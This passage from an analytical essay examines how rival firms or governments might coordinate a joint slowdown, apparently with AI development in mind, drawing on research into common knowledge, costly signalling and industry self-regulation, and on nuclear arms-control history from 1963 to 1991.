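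De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026) argue in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge* that people treat an openly witnessed event as a good reason to assume an endless list of who knows what. People don't think through the list itself. In one of the studies, 57 people watched cartoons of two library guards seeing a coffee spill, then judged whether one of the guards had reason to believe a thought with 18 layers of the guards knowing what each other knew. When the guards could see each other watching, 89.5 percent agreed, compared with only 17.5 percent when bookshelves hid the guards from each other.

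The 17.5 percent assumed too much, which is easy to do. De Freitas and Pinker themselves overestimated how many layers one situation in their studies justified, and Huang spotted the error. Such mistakes could help firms coordinate after private assurances that in theory should not be enough. They could also lead a firm to slow down because it wrongly thinks everyone has received the message.

Steven Pinker's 2025 book, *When Everyone Knows That Everyone Knows...*, applies the idea to money, power and everyday life. In an interview with Social Science Bites, he argues that common knowledge lets people achieve together what none could achieve alone. In his view, autocrats fear common knowledge of their failings because no regime has enough firepower to intimidate every citizen.

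Two firms can coordinate without common knowledge in the strict sense if each trusts that a message has reached the other. The claim that coordination requires common knowledge is therefore too strong if taken literally. De Freitas and colleagues use the term loosely, to include credible beliefs, which makes the claim much easier to accept.

### Hidden and misjudged wishes

A public call may also correct mistakes about what other people want. In pluralistic ignorance, people misjudge what most others think, often believing that a view they share with the majority is unpopular. The economist Timur Kuran described a related problem, preference falsification, in which people misrepresent what they want in public because being honest would hurt them. For instance, a manager who would welcome a slowdown might praise speed in every meeting, and colleagues who would also welcome one might copy that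 enthusiasm.

Kuran used an example with ten people to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone. Each person joins a protest once a certain percentage of the population is protesting, and the ten thresholds are 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100. The first person protests alone, because one person is only 10 percent and the next two are waiting for 20. If one of those two had a threshold of 10 instead, that person would join and bring the protest to 20 percent, the next would then join, and the protest would grow to nine of the ten. An observer could hardly have seen this difference beforehand. Petitions, including those by employees at AI companies, can help people discover how many others feel as they do.

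The best-known evidence of misjudged support for collective action comes from climate surveys. Andre, Boneva, Chopra and Falk surveyed nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries. *Why global support for climate action is 'systematically underestimated'* (Evans, 2024) reports their finding that 69 percent were willing to give 1 percent of their income to fight global warming. A majority were willing in 114 countries, but in 110 countries most respondents thought that fewer than half of their fellow citizens were. Andre and colleagues consider this pessimism harmful because people contribute more when they expect others to.

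Correcting the pessimism has had little effect on what people are willing to do. *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* (Geiger, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 3,653 people in 11 countries. On average, participants underestimated the share of their fellow citizens who believed in human-caused climate change, by about 8 percentage points in Indonesia and 21 in Brazil. Giving believers the true figure made them slightly more willing to voice their opinion, but no more willing to change their lifestyle or support government action. In a follow-up in Brazil, the true figure raised estimates by about 11 points, so people had not simply ignored it.

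Tiede, Maur and Betsch also measured what people did. In one survey, they asked people whether they would give 1 percent of their household income to the environmental charity WWF, then gave them the chance to do it (reported in Milligan 2026, *Correcting climate 'misperceptions' may not boost climate action*).

| | Actual share | What participants guessed |
|---|---|---|
| Said they would donate | 37% | 34% |
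| Donated | 4% | 23% |

In later surveys, hearing that 68 percent of people were willing to contribute made participants more likely to say they would donate, but had no clear effect on whether they did. Tiede and colleagues think that pluralistic ignorance may partly reflect a general habit of guessing too close to the middle, which would lead people to underestimate large shares, such as the share who support climate action, and overestimate small ones, such as the share who pay for it. If rivals make the same mistake, they may underestimate how many others want a slowdown and overestimate how many would carry one out.

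These surveys don't fully test a public call, because participants learned the figures individually and had no reason to think that everyone else was learning them too. Giving to WWF may also be more like a prisoner's dilemma than an assurance game, since a donor has much the same reason to keep the money whether or not others give. The results are still a good reason to doubt that showing people that a wish is widely shared will be enough to change their behavior.

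### The nuclear freeze campaign

In 1980 the American defense researcher Randall Forsberg wrote a memorandum, "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race", which is generally considered the origin of the nuclear freeze campaign, according to the National Academies. Forsberg asked the United States and the Soviet Union for a mutual, verifiable freeze on testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Wittner, in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, describes a plan to win over peace groups first, then major interest groups and the wider public, before taking the issue into elections.

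The campaign made public support for a freeze visible. In June 1982, perhaps a million people demonstrated in New York. Ten states held referendums on a freeze that year, and voters approved it in all but Arizona. The News International's *The proposal* puts public support in polls at 72 percent.

Congress was less committed. The House of Representatives narrowly rejected a freeze resolution in August 1982, then passed one in May 1983 by 278 votes to 149, after adding a provision that would end the freeze if arms reductions did not follow. Later that month the House also voted to release money for the new MX missile, and in October the Senate rejected the freeze.

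Everyone can see the result of a referendum and knows that others can see it too. Members of Congress learned from the votes what their constituents wanted, and knew that their opponents in the next election had learned it too. But it was the American and Soviet governments that had to coordinate. Soviet leaders could see that American voters wanted a mutual halt, but they could infer little from this about what President Ronald Reagan would do. The campaign therefore had to work mainly by putting pressure on Reagan at home.

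Reagan's administration took that pressure seriously. In 1982 it set up a group drawn from several departments to counter the campaign's influence on public opinion, according to *The SDI*, a history of the movement. That November, Reagan claimed that Soviet agents had instigated the movement. The administration also moved toward negotiation. The New Leader's *Nuclear Arms Control*, written during the debate, warned that the White House might have to begin talks on long-range weapons much sooner than it wanted, and the talks began in June 1982. Terry Dolan, a conservative campaigner, complained that the peace movement had "co-opted the administration", though Wittner, in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, considers this exaggerated.

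Historians disagree about how much the campaign achieved. Wittner credits it and other disarmament groups with securing its objectives by the early 1990s. Bradford Martin, in an extract from *The Other Eighties* published by Macmillan, thinks the movement failed to turn its popularity into policy but pushed Reagan to moderate his ambitions and move toward arms reduction talks. Other historians stress how little influence it had in Reagan's second term. Many conservatives credit Reagan's military buildup with ending the Cold War, according to The Nation's *How We Ended the Cold War*.

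The timing fits Martin's view best. Reagan softened his position while the movement was at its height, although West European leaders were also pressing him to negotiate. It is hard to credit the campaign with much of what followed. The first treaty to eliminate a whole class of nuclear missiles was signed in December 1987, well after the movement had declined and more than two years after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. When the United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992, the Soviet Union no longer existed.

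The Arms Control Association's *Call to Halt and Reverse the Nuclear Arms Race* (2025) again asked for a "mutual and verifiable halt", this time from all nuclear-armed states.

### What rivals want and what they will do

A call can make it common knowledge that everyone wants a slowdown without making it common knowledge that anyone intends to slow. Suppose *t* is 0 and each of the five firms thinks there is a 60 percent chance that any given rival wants a joint slowdown. Each also thinks that a rival that wants one has an 80 percent chance of slowing, and that a rival that doesn't will race. Each firm therefore puts the chance of any given rival slowing at 48 percent, and races. If all five then publicly say that they want a slowdown, and believe each other, that estimate rises to 80 percent and all five slow.

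Now suppose each firm thinks that a rival that wants a slowdown has only a 60 percent chance of carrying it out. The same announcements raise the chance of each rival slowing from 36 to 60 percent, which is still below two thirds. All five keep racing, although everyone knows that everyone wants to stop. To change this, they would have to give each other reason to expect action, for example by naming a date for slowing down.

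### Announcing that nobody will go first

People who call for a coordinated slowdown often explain that they can't slow down alone. That may be true, but saying it publicly can also make their refusal to slow down alone common knowledge. When the hockey player told *Newsweek* that he went without a helmet because the others did, he also gave every other player a reason to expect that players would keep going without them.

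Suppose each of the five firms privately thinks each rival has a 70 percent chance of slowing, which is just enough for the firm to slow too. Then all five sign a statement stressing that no company can slow down by itself. If this lowers each firm's estimate to 60 percent, all five race. Morris and Shin find that bad public news can have this effect even when players learn almost nothing about the payoffs from it, because each expects the others to be a little more pessimistic. A firm that discounted the statement might still race because it feared that its rivals had taken the statement seriously.

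Little direct evidence shows that calls for a slowdown do this kind of harm. In Tiede and colleagues' surveys, telling people that only 4 percent had donated had no obvious effect on donations, though donations had little room to fall. Forsberg's call avoided part of the problem by asking both governments to stop at the same time. It could therefore acknowledge that neither would stop alone without suggesting that both would carry on.

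## Costly signals and unilateral first steps

A firm that wants its rivals to expect it to slow down can do something that would make little sense if it planned to keep racing. The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 why this might work, using the example of employers who cannot tell able job applicants from less able ones. Suppose an able worker is worth 2 to an employer and a less able one is worth 1. A unit of education costs the less able worker 1 but the able worker only 0.5, because studying comes more easily. Employers pay 2 to anyone with 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. An able worker studies because she gets 1.25 if she does and 1 if she doesn't. A less able worker doesn't study, because he would get only 0.5 instead of 1. Spence assumed that the education taught nothing useful, as *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) notes, but employers can still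 rely on the diploma to identify able workers.

Expense alone would not have been enough. If studying had cost both workers the same, both would have studied or neither would have.

### A sacrifice that proves nothing

Suppose one of the five firms wants to convince the other four that it will slow, and all four will slow once convinced. An honest firm, with *t* = 0, then slows too and gets 10. If a firm with *t* = 1 plans to exploit the others, it races and gets 12. Either type of firm gets 0 if nobody believes it.

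A sacrifice can't distinguish the honest firm from the cheat if it reduces both firms' payoffs equally, because the cheat has more to gain from being believed. If the honest firm gave 9 to charity, it would still be 1 ahead, but the cheat would be 3 ahead after the same donation, so it would donate too. A donation of 11 would deter only the honest firm.

Threats are often easier to make credible than commitments to slow down. A government that cares about a territory gains more from a rival's retreat than one that is bluffing, so it will accept greater losses to look determined. In a slowdown, the firm willing to sacrifice the most for a good reputation may be the one that intends to abuse it.

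The signal therefore has to hurt a cheat more than an honest firm, and admitting inspectors does this. Suppose any firm that admits inspectors loses secrets worth 2 a year, and the inspectors would discover racing within a month, after which the other four firms would race again. An honest firm that admits them gets 8 for the year. A cheat gets its 12 a year for only one month, which is 1, and loses 2 in secrets, so it ends up with a loss of 1. It would do better to keep the inspectors out, and better still to let them in and really slow down, which would also earn it 8. Rivals may therefore not learn from inspections whether a firm would prefer to race, but they mostly care whether it does.

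### Sinking costs and tying hands

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways for leaders to make their statements believable. They can sink costs, by spending money now on something like a troop mobilization that they can't recover whatever happens, or tie their hands, by arranging to suffer later if they don't do what they said.

The donation to charity was a sunk cost. A firm could instead tie its hands by depositing 3 with a third party and forfeiting the money if it races. This costs an honest firm nothing and, like a fine of more than 2, would make a firm with *t* = 1 slow down as well.

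Quek adds two other kinds of cost. The signaler incurs installment costs over time whatever it does, like the yearly expense of hosting inspectors. It incurs reducible costs in advance but can recover them by keeping its word. A firm that retrains its engineers for other work before a slowdown incurs a reducible cost, because the retraining makes slowing less expensive. Quek asked 1,707 Americans how likely a country was to carry out a threat of war after accepting a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a scale up to 10. A cost of 10 made the threat more credible whichever kind it was, but a cost of 2 did so only if the country could recover it. These results are only suggestive, because the countries had no names or histories and respondents judged threats of war rather than promises of restraint.

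In an earlier experiment by Quek, determined players were more likely to pay for a signal, so the signal was informative. But their opponents were no more likely to give way when they saw one.

Fearon thought leaders should generally prefer to tie their hands rather than sink costs. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, argues that leaders hardly ever tie their hands when war is at stake, because they fear being dragged into the wrong war. They write loopholes into alliance treaties, for example, and would rather sink costs, which leaves them free to change their minds. Reiter does not extend this argument to other commitments, but a leader who promises restraint similarly fears being stuck with the promise while a rival pulls ahead, and will be tempted to add an expiry date.

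### Whether voters punish a broken promise

A public call could bind a leader without any deposit if the public punished leaders who broke their word. In 1994, Fearon called this punishment an audience cost and suggested that democracies could make more believable threats because their leaders face more of it.

*Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz 2007) provided the first direct evidence. Tomz asked Americans to judge a president's response to one country invading another. Some read that the president had stayed out, while others read that the president had threatened to use force and then stayed out. People thought worse of the president who had made an empty threat, and their disapproval grew the more the president had escalated before backing down.

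Later researchers have mostly accepted that audience costs exist but questioned how much they matter. Trager (2024), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, points out that Tomz did not compare them with the support a leader would lose by going to war. A leader who would lose more support by fighting than by backing down may still bluff. The size of the penalty also matters for a slowdown. In the five-firm example with *t* = 1, the public would have to take more than 2 from the payoff of a firm that raced while the others slowed.

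Some of the disapproval Tomz measured may also have been a reaction to the threat itself rather than to the broken promise. Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, found that people punish leaders both for inconsistency and for threatening force in the first place. A promise to slow down threatens nobody, so a leader who broke one would be punished only for inconsistency. Chaudoin (2012), in *Promises or Policies?*, found that people who already had a view on trade policy were not much bothered when a leader broke a trade agreement. Voters who never wanted a slowdown will probably forgive a leader who abandons one.

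The historical evidence for audience costs is weaker than the survey evidence. Quek cites the historian Marc Trachtenberg, who studied a dozen crises between great powers and found little sign that audience costs played a crucial part in any of them. Many calls for a slowdown also make no promise, so an audience has no broken promise to punish.

### How large a first step should be

A firm or government can cooperate a little and see what the other side does, instead of sending a separate signal. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) showed that this can work if trustworthy players will risk more for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones. They have reason to, because cooperating means giving up a chance to exploit the other player, and only untrustworthy players want that chance.

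Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, set out Kydd's two-player, two-round model. Benign players have the preferences of an assurance game, and hostile players have those of a prisoner's dilemma. Each player knows only its own type. If both cooperate, a benign player gets 2 and a hostile one gets 1. A player who defects while the other cooperates gets 1 if benign and 2 if hostile. A player of either type gets −1 for cooperating alone, and both players get 0 if both defect. First-round payoffs are these amounts multiplied by a number that represents the stakes of that round.

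Suppose each player thinks there is a one in three chance that the other is benign. At those odds, even a benign player would not cooperate if there were only one round. The table gives a player's expected total over two rounds, assuming that only benign opponents cooperate in the first round and that everyone takes cooperation in that round as proof that a player is benign.

| Stakes of the first round | Benign player who cooperates first | Benign player who defects first | Hostile player who cooperates first | Hostile player who defects first |
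|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 1.00 | −0.33 | 2.00 |

With stakes of 0.2, a hostile player also does better by cooperating first and then exploiting the other in the more valuable second round, so cooperation doesn't show which type a player is. With stakes of 3, a benign player won't risk cooperating. Between two thirds and 2, only benign players cooperate, so each player learns whether the other is benign or hostile.

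Kydd proved that a suitable size for the first step exists however little the players trust each other, but it may be hard to find. If the chance that the other player is benign is one in ten, the stakes must be between 0.20 and 0.25. Real governments don't know either number with nearly that much precision.

Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, nearly all Purdue undergraduates. The players behaved roughly as Kydd expected. Benign players made up less than 60 percent of those who cooperated in the first round when the stakes were 0.2, and nearly 85 percent when they were 2. Pairs of benign players cooperated most in the second round after medium stakes, so a well-chosen first step seems to help. But they cooperated much less than the model predicts. When players started with little trust, benign pairs failed to cooperate in the second round 60 to 80 percent of the time, even after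 medium stakes.

### Osgood's graduated steps

The psychologist Charles Osgood had proposed something similar for the Cold War in 1962, without the mathematics. Under his plan, usually called GRIT (graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction), one side announces a small concession in advance, carries it out on schedule and invites the other to match it. Peace Magazine's *Escalation or Reconciliation* describes it as a plan to make larger moves if the other side reciprocates. Osgood wanted the concessions to vary in kind and to continue for some time even if the other side did not reply. The side making them would keep enough weapons to defend itself and respond if the other took advantage.

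*Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals* (Lindskold and Collins, 1978) tested a version of this in a 30-round prisoner's dilemma, in which groups and individuals played against one of four programmed strategies. The strategy based on GRIT combined a statement of general intention, truthful announcements of each choice and some retaliation against exploitation. It drew more cooperation than the others, including one that simply copied the opponent's last move.

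Osgood and Kydd disagree slightly about how large the first concession should be. Osgood started small so that nobody would be in danger, but in Kydd's model a rival should dismiss a concession that a cheat could easily make. A long series of small concessions partly solves this problem, since a cheat would have to keep giving up opportunities. But a long series takes time, and the first mover's generals or shareholders may lose patience.

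### Kennedy's pledge of June 1963

In December 1962, two months after the Cuban Missile Crisis, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev wrote to President John F. Kennedy that it was time to end nuclear tests for good, according to American University's *JFK's AU Speech* (2013). On June 10, 1963, Kennedy gave a speech at the university announcing talks in Moscow on a comprehensive test ban. He added that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not, and would not be the first to resume.

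The United States gave up fairly little by pledging not to test in the atmosphere. It had finished a large series of atmospheric tests the previous November and could continue testing underground. But the Soviet Union had also just finished a large series, so neither country could easily accuse the other of stopping at a convenient moment. Atmospheric tests are also hard to hide, because they spread radioactive material that other countries can collect.

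Some Americans disliked even this much. The Council on Foreign Relations quotes an Ohio newspaper that called the speech an "appeasement cue". Khrushchev liked the speech very much and praised it to the chief American negotiator on July 26, as the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* records. Ten days after the speech, the two countries agreed to set up a hotline, and on July 25 American, Soviet and British negotiators initialed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater.

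It is hard to say how much the pledge contributed. Khrushchev already wanted a treaty, and the two governments had arranged the Moscow talks before Kennedy spoke. The treaty also left out underground tests, mainly because the two governments could not agree on inspections, and both countries went on testing underground for decades.

### The Soviet moratorium of 1985 to 1987

On July 28, 1985, a few months after coming to power, Mikhail Gorbachev wrote to President Ronald Reagan that the Soviet Union would stop all nuclear tests from August 6 until the end of the year, and for longer if the United States stopped too. He extended the halt several times. Bidgood and Revill (2026), in *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, count more than 20 American tests during the 19 months it lasted.

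Reagan's officials had several reasons for distrusting the offer. Khrushchev had started a moratorium in 1958 and abruptly resumed testing three years later. Some officials believed the Soviet Union had rushed through an unusual number of tests just before stopping, and Reagan told reporters that the Soviets had "finished their tests" and wanted to keep the Americans from catching up. Gorbachev also announced the moratorium publicly a day after writing to Reagan, which the American diplomat Jack Matlock took as a sign that Gorbachev did not expect agreement.

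In December 1985 Gorbachev offered to let American inspectors into the Soviet Union to resolve suspicions of cheating if the United States joined the halt. A cheat would find that offer harder to make. Time magazine reported that the administration, which had dismissed the moratorium as propaganda, suddenly began to listen. One would expect that response, given the inspectors in the five-firm example.

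On December 23, 1985, Reagan concluded that the United States would have to keep testing for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons for its security. In March 1986 Gorbachev promised not to test until the next American test, and the White House gave much the same answer as in December, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Won’t Test A-Arms if U.S. Doesn’t*. That December the Soviet Union complained in a statement that it could not show restraint alone forever (Los Angeles Times, 1986). It resumed testing in February 1987, after another American test.

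### The nuclear initiatives of 1991

On September 27, 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced on television that the United States would destroy all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, remove short-range nuclear weapons from its ships, take its bombers off alert and cancel several new missiles. He said he would do this whether or not the Soviet Union responded, but invited it to take similar steps. On October 5, Gorbachev announced comparable measures and added a one-year halt to nuclear tests. *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* (Koch, 2018) reports that the American stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994.

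These concessions were far larger than Kennedy's and much harder to check. The promises were not legally binding and, according to Corin's *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives*, could not be verified. Parts of them were also easy to reverse. The Arms Control Association notes that the United States implicitly kept the right to return nuclear weapons to its ships in a crisis, much as Reiter would expect.

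| First step | What the first mover gave up | How easily others could check | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy, 1963 | Atmospheric tests, after completing a large series | Easily | A hotline agreement in 10 days and a partial test ban within two months |
| Gorbachev, 1985 | All nuclear tests, for 19 months | Easily for large explosions, less so for small ones | More than 20 American tests |
| Bush, 1991 | Thousands of short-range weapons and several new missiles | With great difficulty | A similar Soviet list in eight days |

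### Why the United States did not match the moratorium

Gorbachev's halt achieved less than Bush's initiatives, which nobody could verify, even though size and ease of checking favored the halt. What the other side wanted better explains the difference. Reagan's government was building a new generation of nuclear weapons and thought it needed to test them, so perfect evidence of Soviet sincerity would have removed one objection but left the main one. Signals of good intentions can start a joint slowdown only when the rival would slow down once convinced, as the other four firms were assumed to do.

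In 1991 the US and Soviet governments each had reasons to cut their nuclear arsenals even if the other did not. A failed coup that August had made Bush's advisers worry about who controlled the Soviet arsenal, and Bush also wanted to save money. The US Navy was already interested in getting rid of some of its nuclear missiles. Gorbachev's government was nearly bankrupt. The Los Angeles Times' *Bush Acted to Help Gorbachev Control A-Arms* observed that Gorbachev had been urging many of the measures for years, and the National Security Archive (2016) reaches the same conclusion from declassified documents. Because Bush was in effect accepting old Soviet offers, his initiative is a poor example of a first step winning over a reluctant rival. It still made a difference, because some senior Soviet officials doubted that it was genuine and had to be persuaded to respond.

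The 1963 case comes closest to an assurance game. Each government was willing to give up atmospheric tests if the other did, and each could see whether the other had.

Bidgood and Revill mention other differences. By 1991 both countries had mostly finished modernizing their arsenals, whereas in 1985 the American program was well under way and the Soviet one was winding down. Relations were also far better in 1991. Bush telephoned Gorbachev before speaking on television, and they had known each other for years. Bidgood and Revill conclude that such signals work only if a fair amount of trust already exists, which fits Yoder and Haynes's results better than Kydd's theory. There are too few cases to separate these explanations properly, but in his reasoning in December 1985, Reagan gave most weight to the American wish to keep testing.

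### What the unmatched moratorium achieved

The moratorium did not stop any American tests, as far as anyone knows, but it did make the Soviet Union more open. In 1986 the Soviet Academy of Sciences let a private American group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, install earthquake sensors around the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. *Soviets to resume N-testing*, a newspaper report from February 1987, explains that the scientists wanted to show that a test ban could be verified. When the moratorium ended, the Soviet authorities let the scientists stay. They told the group to switch off its equipment for at least three days, the Associated Press reported.

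Government experts from the two countries met six times between July 1986 and July 1987 to discuss testing. In 1988 each side visited the other's test site and measured an explosion there. In 1990 they ratified two treaties from the 1970s that limited the size of underground explosions. Bidgood and Revill think the moratorium helped by reviving the subject.

The moratorium probably deserves only part of the credit. Reagan had proposed exchanging visits to test sites in 1984, before Gorbachev took office, and the official visits followed the American agenda of improving verification of existing limits. The private sensors are easier to credit to the moratorium, since there would have been little point in monitoring a halt that did not exist. Scholars cited by Bidgood and Revill also argue that Gorbachev's persistence gradually weakened Western suspicion, which may have helped in negotiations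 on other weapons.

Gorbachev's second testing halt, announced in October 1991 and later extended by Boris Yeltsin, did better than the first. It prompted members of Congress from both parties to introduce a bill for an American pause. The bill became law a year later, when the United States had much less use for new weapons than in 1985. A first step that fails because a rival wants to keep going may be worth repeating when the rival's interests change.

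### Steps short of full compliance

None of these leaders did everything he was asking for. Kennedy wanted to end all tests but gave up only atmospheric ones. Bush kept most of his long-range missiles. Even Gorbachev, who stopped testing completely, kept the right to start again. A speaker who will not slow down alone can therefore still take a partial step, and rivals and the public can reasonably ask what that step will be.

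A partial step can spread without winning over the main rivals. In 2022 the United States promised not to destroy satellites in tests of missiles launched from the ground. The promise required little sacrifice, and it was easy to check because the debris is visible from Earth. Bidgood and Revill report that the UN General Assembly endorsed the idea that year and 54 space companies later did too, but that the other major space powers have not made the same promise.

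A rival may also pretend to follow. President Richard Nixon unilaterally renounced biological weapons in 1969, since the United States had a large nuclear arsenal and little use for them. His decision helped produce the 1972 convention banning such weapons, but the convention had no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then, despite Nixon's example, secretly built the largest biological weapons program in history. Nixon had given up little that he wanted, so the deception harmed the United States less than it might have.

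A firm that would lose a lot by complying fully can still lose little by taking a partial step. In the five-firm example, a firm that slows alone loses 4 over a year but only about 0.33 over one month. If the other four firms then join for the remaining eleven months, the firm gains about 9.2, so slowing for the first month is worth trying if the chance that they will join is more than about 4 percent. The real loss could be larger, since a month's delay may permanently lose the firm a customer or a discovery.

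A firm with *t* = 1 could pause for a month as well, hoping to race for the other eleven while its rivals slowed. The pause will be more convincing if the firm also admits inspectors and lets them stay after the month ends. AI companies have tried partial steps of both kinds, delaying products and letting in outside evaluators.

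## Industries that ask for rules binding everyone

A firm that doubts its rivals will follow its first step can ask a government to require them to. The ecologist Garrett Hardin (1968), in *The Tragedy of the Commons*, gave the classic argument for such rules. Hardin noted that a bank robber treats the bank as common property, and that societies forbid robbery rather than merely appeal to robbers' sense of responsibility. He thought they should deal with pollution in the same way, through "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon by the majority of the people affected". People already accept compulsory taxes, though they grumble about them, because voluntary taxes would favor people without a conscience.

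All five firms in the prisoner's dilemma would vote for such a law, because with a large enough fine for racing, every firm slows and gets 10 instead of 0. But each firm would prefer a law that binds only the other four, since it would then get 12. A firm can therefore sincerely want a joint slowdown and still lobby for an exemption.

### Less flattering motives

A firm may also want a rule because it would hurt competitors. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, showed how firms can profit by raising their rivals' costs, even if their own costs also rise. Suppose a large firm can make a product for $8 and its smaller rivals can make it for $10. Competition among the rivals keeps the price at $10, so the large firm earns $2 on each unit. A new safety rule then adds $1 per unit to the large firm's costs and $3 to its rivals', because they spread the cost of testing over fewer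 sales. The price rises to $13 and the large firm earns $4 on each unit, so its total profit rises by a third even if it sells a third fewer units.

*Raising rivals' fixed costs*, by Hviid and Olczak, explains why raising rivals' costs is a more credible strategy than selling at a loss until they go out of business. The firm can gain immediately, and its rivals don't have to leave the market. A slowdown that freezes everyone in place can have a similar effect, because the leader keeps its lead. Germany objected to Churchill's naval holiday for this reason, and critics make a related objection when AI companies ask for regulation.

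Commercial interests may also have allies with better motives. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (Yandle, 1983) takes its title from American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, benefited because their legal competitors had to close for the day. Yandle concluded that industry and labor want regulators to protect them from competition, technological change and losses (reprinted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day*, 2025). A company whose product is about to become obsolete might therefore support a slowdown that others want for safety.

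The bootleggers' support is a reason to look closely at what each group wants in the law, though it doesn't make the Baptists wrong. Both groups want liquor shops closed on Sunday, but only the Baptists want the police to raid the bootleggers.

An industry may also offer to restrain itself to avoid government regulation. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) model this in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, where consumers have to spend time and money to get a law passed. Suppose a strict law would be worth 10 to them and campaigning for it would cost them 4. They would gain 6 by campaigning, so if the industry voluntarily cleans up enough to give them slightly more than 6, they won't campaign. The industry avoids the strict law, and the consumers are no worse off than if they had fought for it. Maxwell and colleagues also found that American firms released less toxic pollution when the threat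 of regulation, measured by membership in conservation groups, was greater.

Self-regulation of this kind can therefore benefit everyone under some conditions. But Egorov and Harstad (2017), in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, find that it causes delays as well as saving administrative costs. An industry in a race may want self-regulation mainly for the delay.

These motives lead to different requests.

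| Motive | What the industry asks for | What it resists |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual coercion | An enforceable rule that covers every serious rival | Rules that bind it but not its rivals, such as a national law in a global market |
| Raising rivals' costs | Standards it already meets, or limits based on past output | Rules that cost it as much as its rivals, such as permits sold at auction |
| Profiting from a moral campaign | The campaigners' rule, in a form that protects its own sales | Other ways of reaching the same moral goal that would reduce those sales |
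| Forestalling law | A voluntary code, and time to see whether it works | Binding targets, outside inspectors and penalties |

A firm's actions before any law exists are harder to interpret. Innes and Sam (2008) note that a firm might cut its pollution voluntarily to deter lobbying for tighter standards, or to encourage tighter standards that would hurt its rivals. A request for one worldwide standard is also ambiguous, because it could come from a firm that fears being undercut or from one with a head start. The best test is whether the firm would still support the rule in a form that took away its advantage.

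### Whether voluntary measures reduce support for law

Self-regulation can forestall a law only if it satisfies some of the people demanding one. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) tested this on voters, activists and government officials. Fairly modest voluntary environmental programs made all three groups less likely to seek much stricter regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined.

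Kim, Macey and Underhill (2023), in *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, mostly did not find that companies' voluntary efforts reduce support for regulation. They ran two experiments with more than 2,800 Americans. In the first, reading about Coca-Cola's pledges on plastic waste did not change support for laws requiring deposits on bottles. The second was about insecticides that harm bees, the subject on which Malhotra and colleagues had found the largest effect. Reading about Walmart's voluntary efforts raised support for regulation by about 3 points out of 100. It made people think Walmart was less likely to oppose the rules, a belief associated with more support, but also that somebody was already fixing the problem, a belief associated with less support.

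Kim and colleagues also repeated the earlier test, in which a whole industry acts. They found no effect in the full sample, and a drop of less than 2 points among participants who had taken in what they read. This is good evidence that voluntary measures do little to change ordinary voters' views, but the study did not test activists or officials, who have more influence over what becomes law.

### Responsible Care

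The American chemical industry started Responsible Care, its best-known voluntary program, in 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent between 1980 and 1990. The main trade association required its roughly 180 member firms to adopt six codes with more than 100 management practices.

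The codes specified what procedures firms should have but not how much pollution they should cut. Each firm set its own targets and assessed its own progress. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled anyone for failing.

King and Lenox compared members with other chemical firms using federal records of toxic emissions from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and adjusted for each plant's size and products. Firms that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to be members. After the program began, members improved more slowly than non-members in some of the models, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms. They were therefore cautious about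 concluding that the program did harm, but more confident that it had not made members improve faster.

The industry as a whole cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Improvement sped up after 1990, but mainly among firms outside the Responsible Care program. One possible reason is that members could point to the program when criticized, which left nonmembers more exposed to criticism.

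Later studies of the program's early years found worse results for pollution but better results for safety. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with similar plants outside the program. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, found that the program prevented between 0.66 and 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, depending on the method. Companies have more reason of their own to prevent accidents than to cut pollution, because accidents can destroy expensive equipment and attract news coverage.

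Members also gained in ways unrelated to emissions. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical company did less damage to the others after Responsible Care began. *Does voluntary self-regulation provide regulatory relief?* (2018) found that members received fewer planned visits from federal workplace safety inspectors. These findings fit the theory that industries regulate themselves to avoid government oversight, although the inspectors may simply have believed that members were safer.

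King and Lenox suspected that the program needed "informed outsiders" who could check and punish members. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported that the industry was answering such criticism by pointing to a modernized management system and outside verification of a new security program. From 2005, every member had to obtain outside certification.

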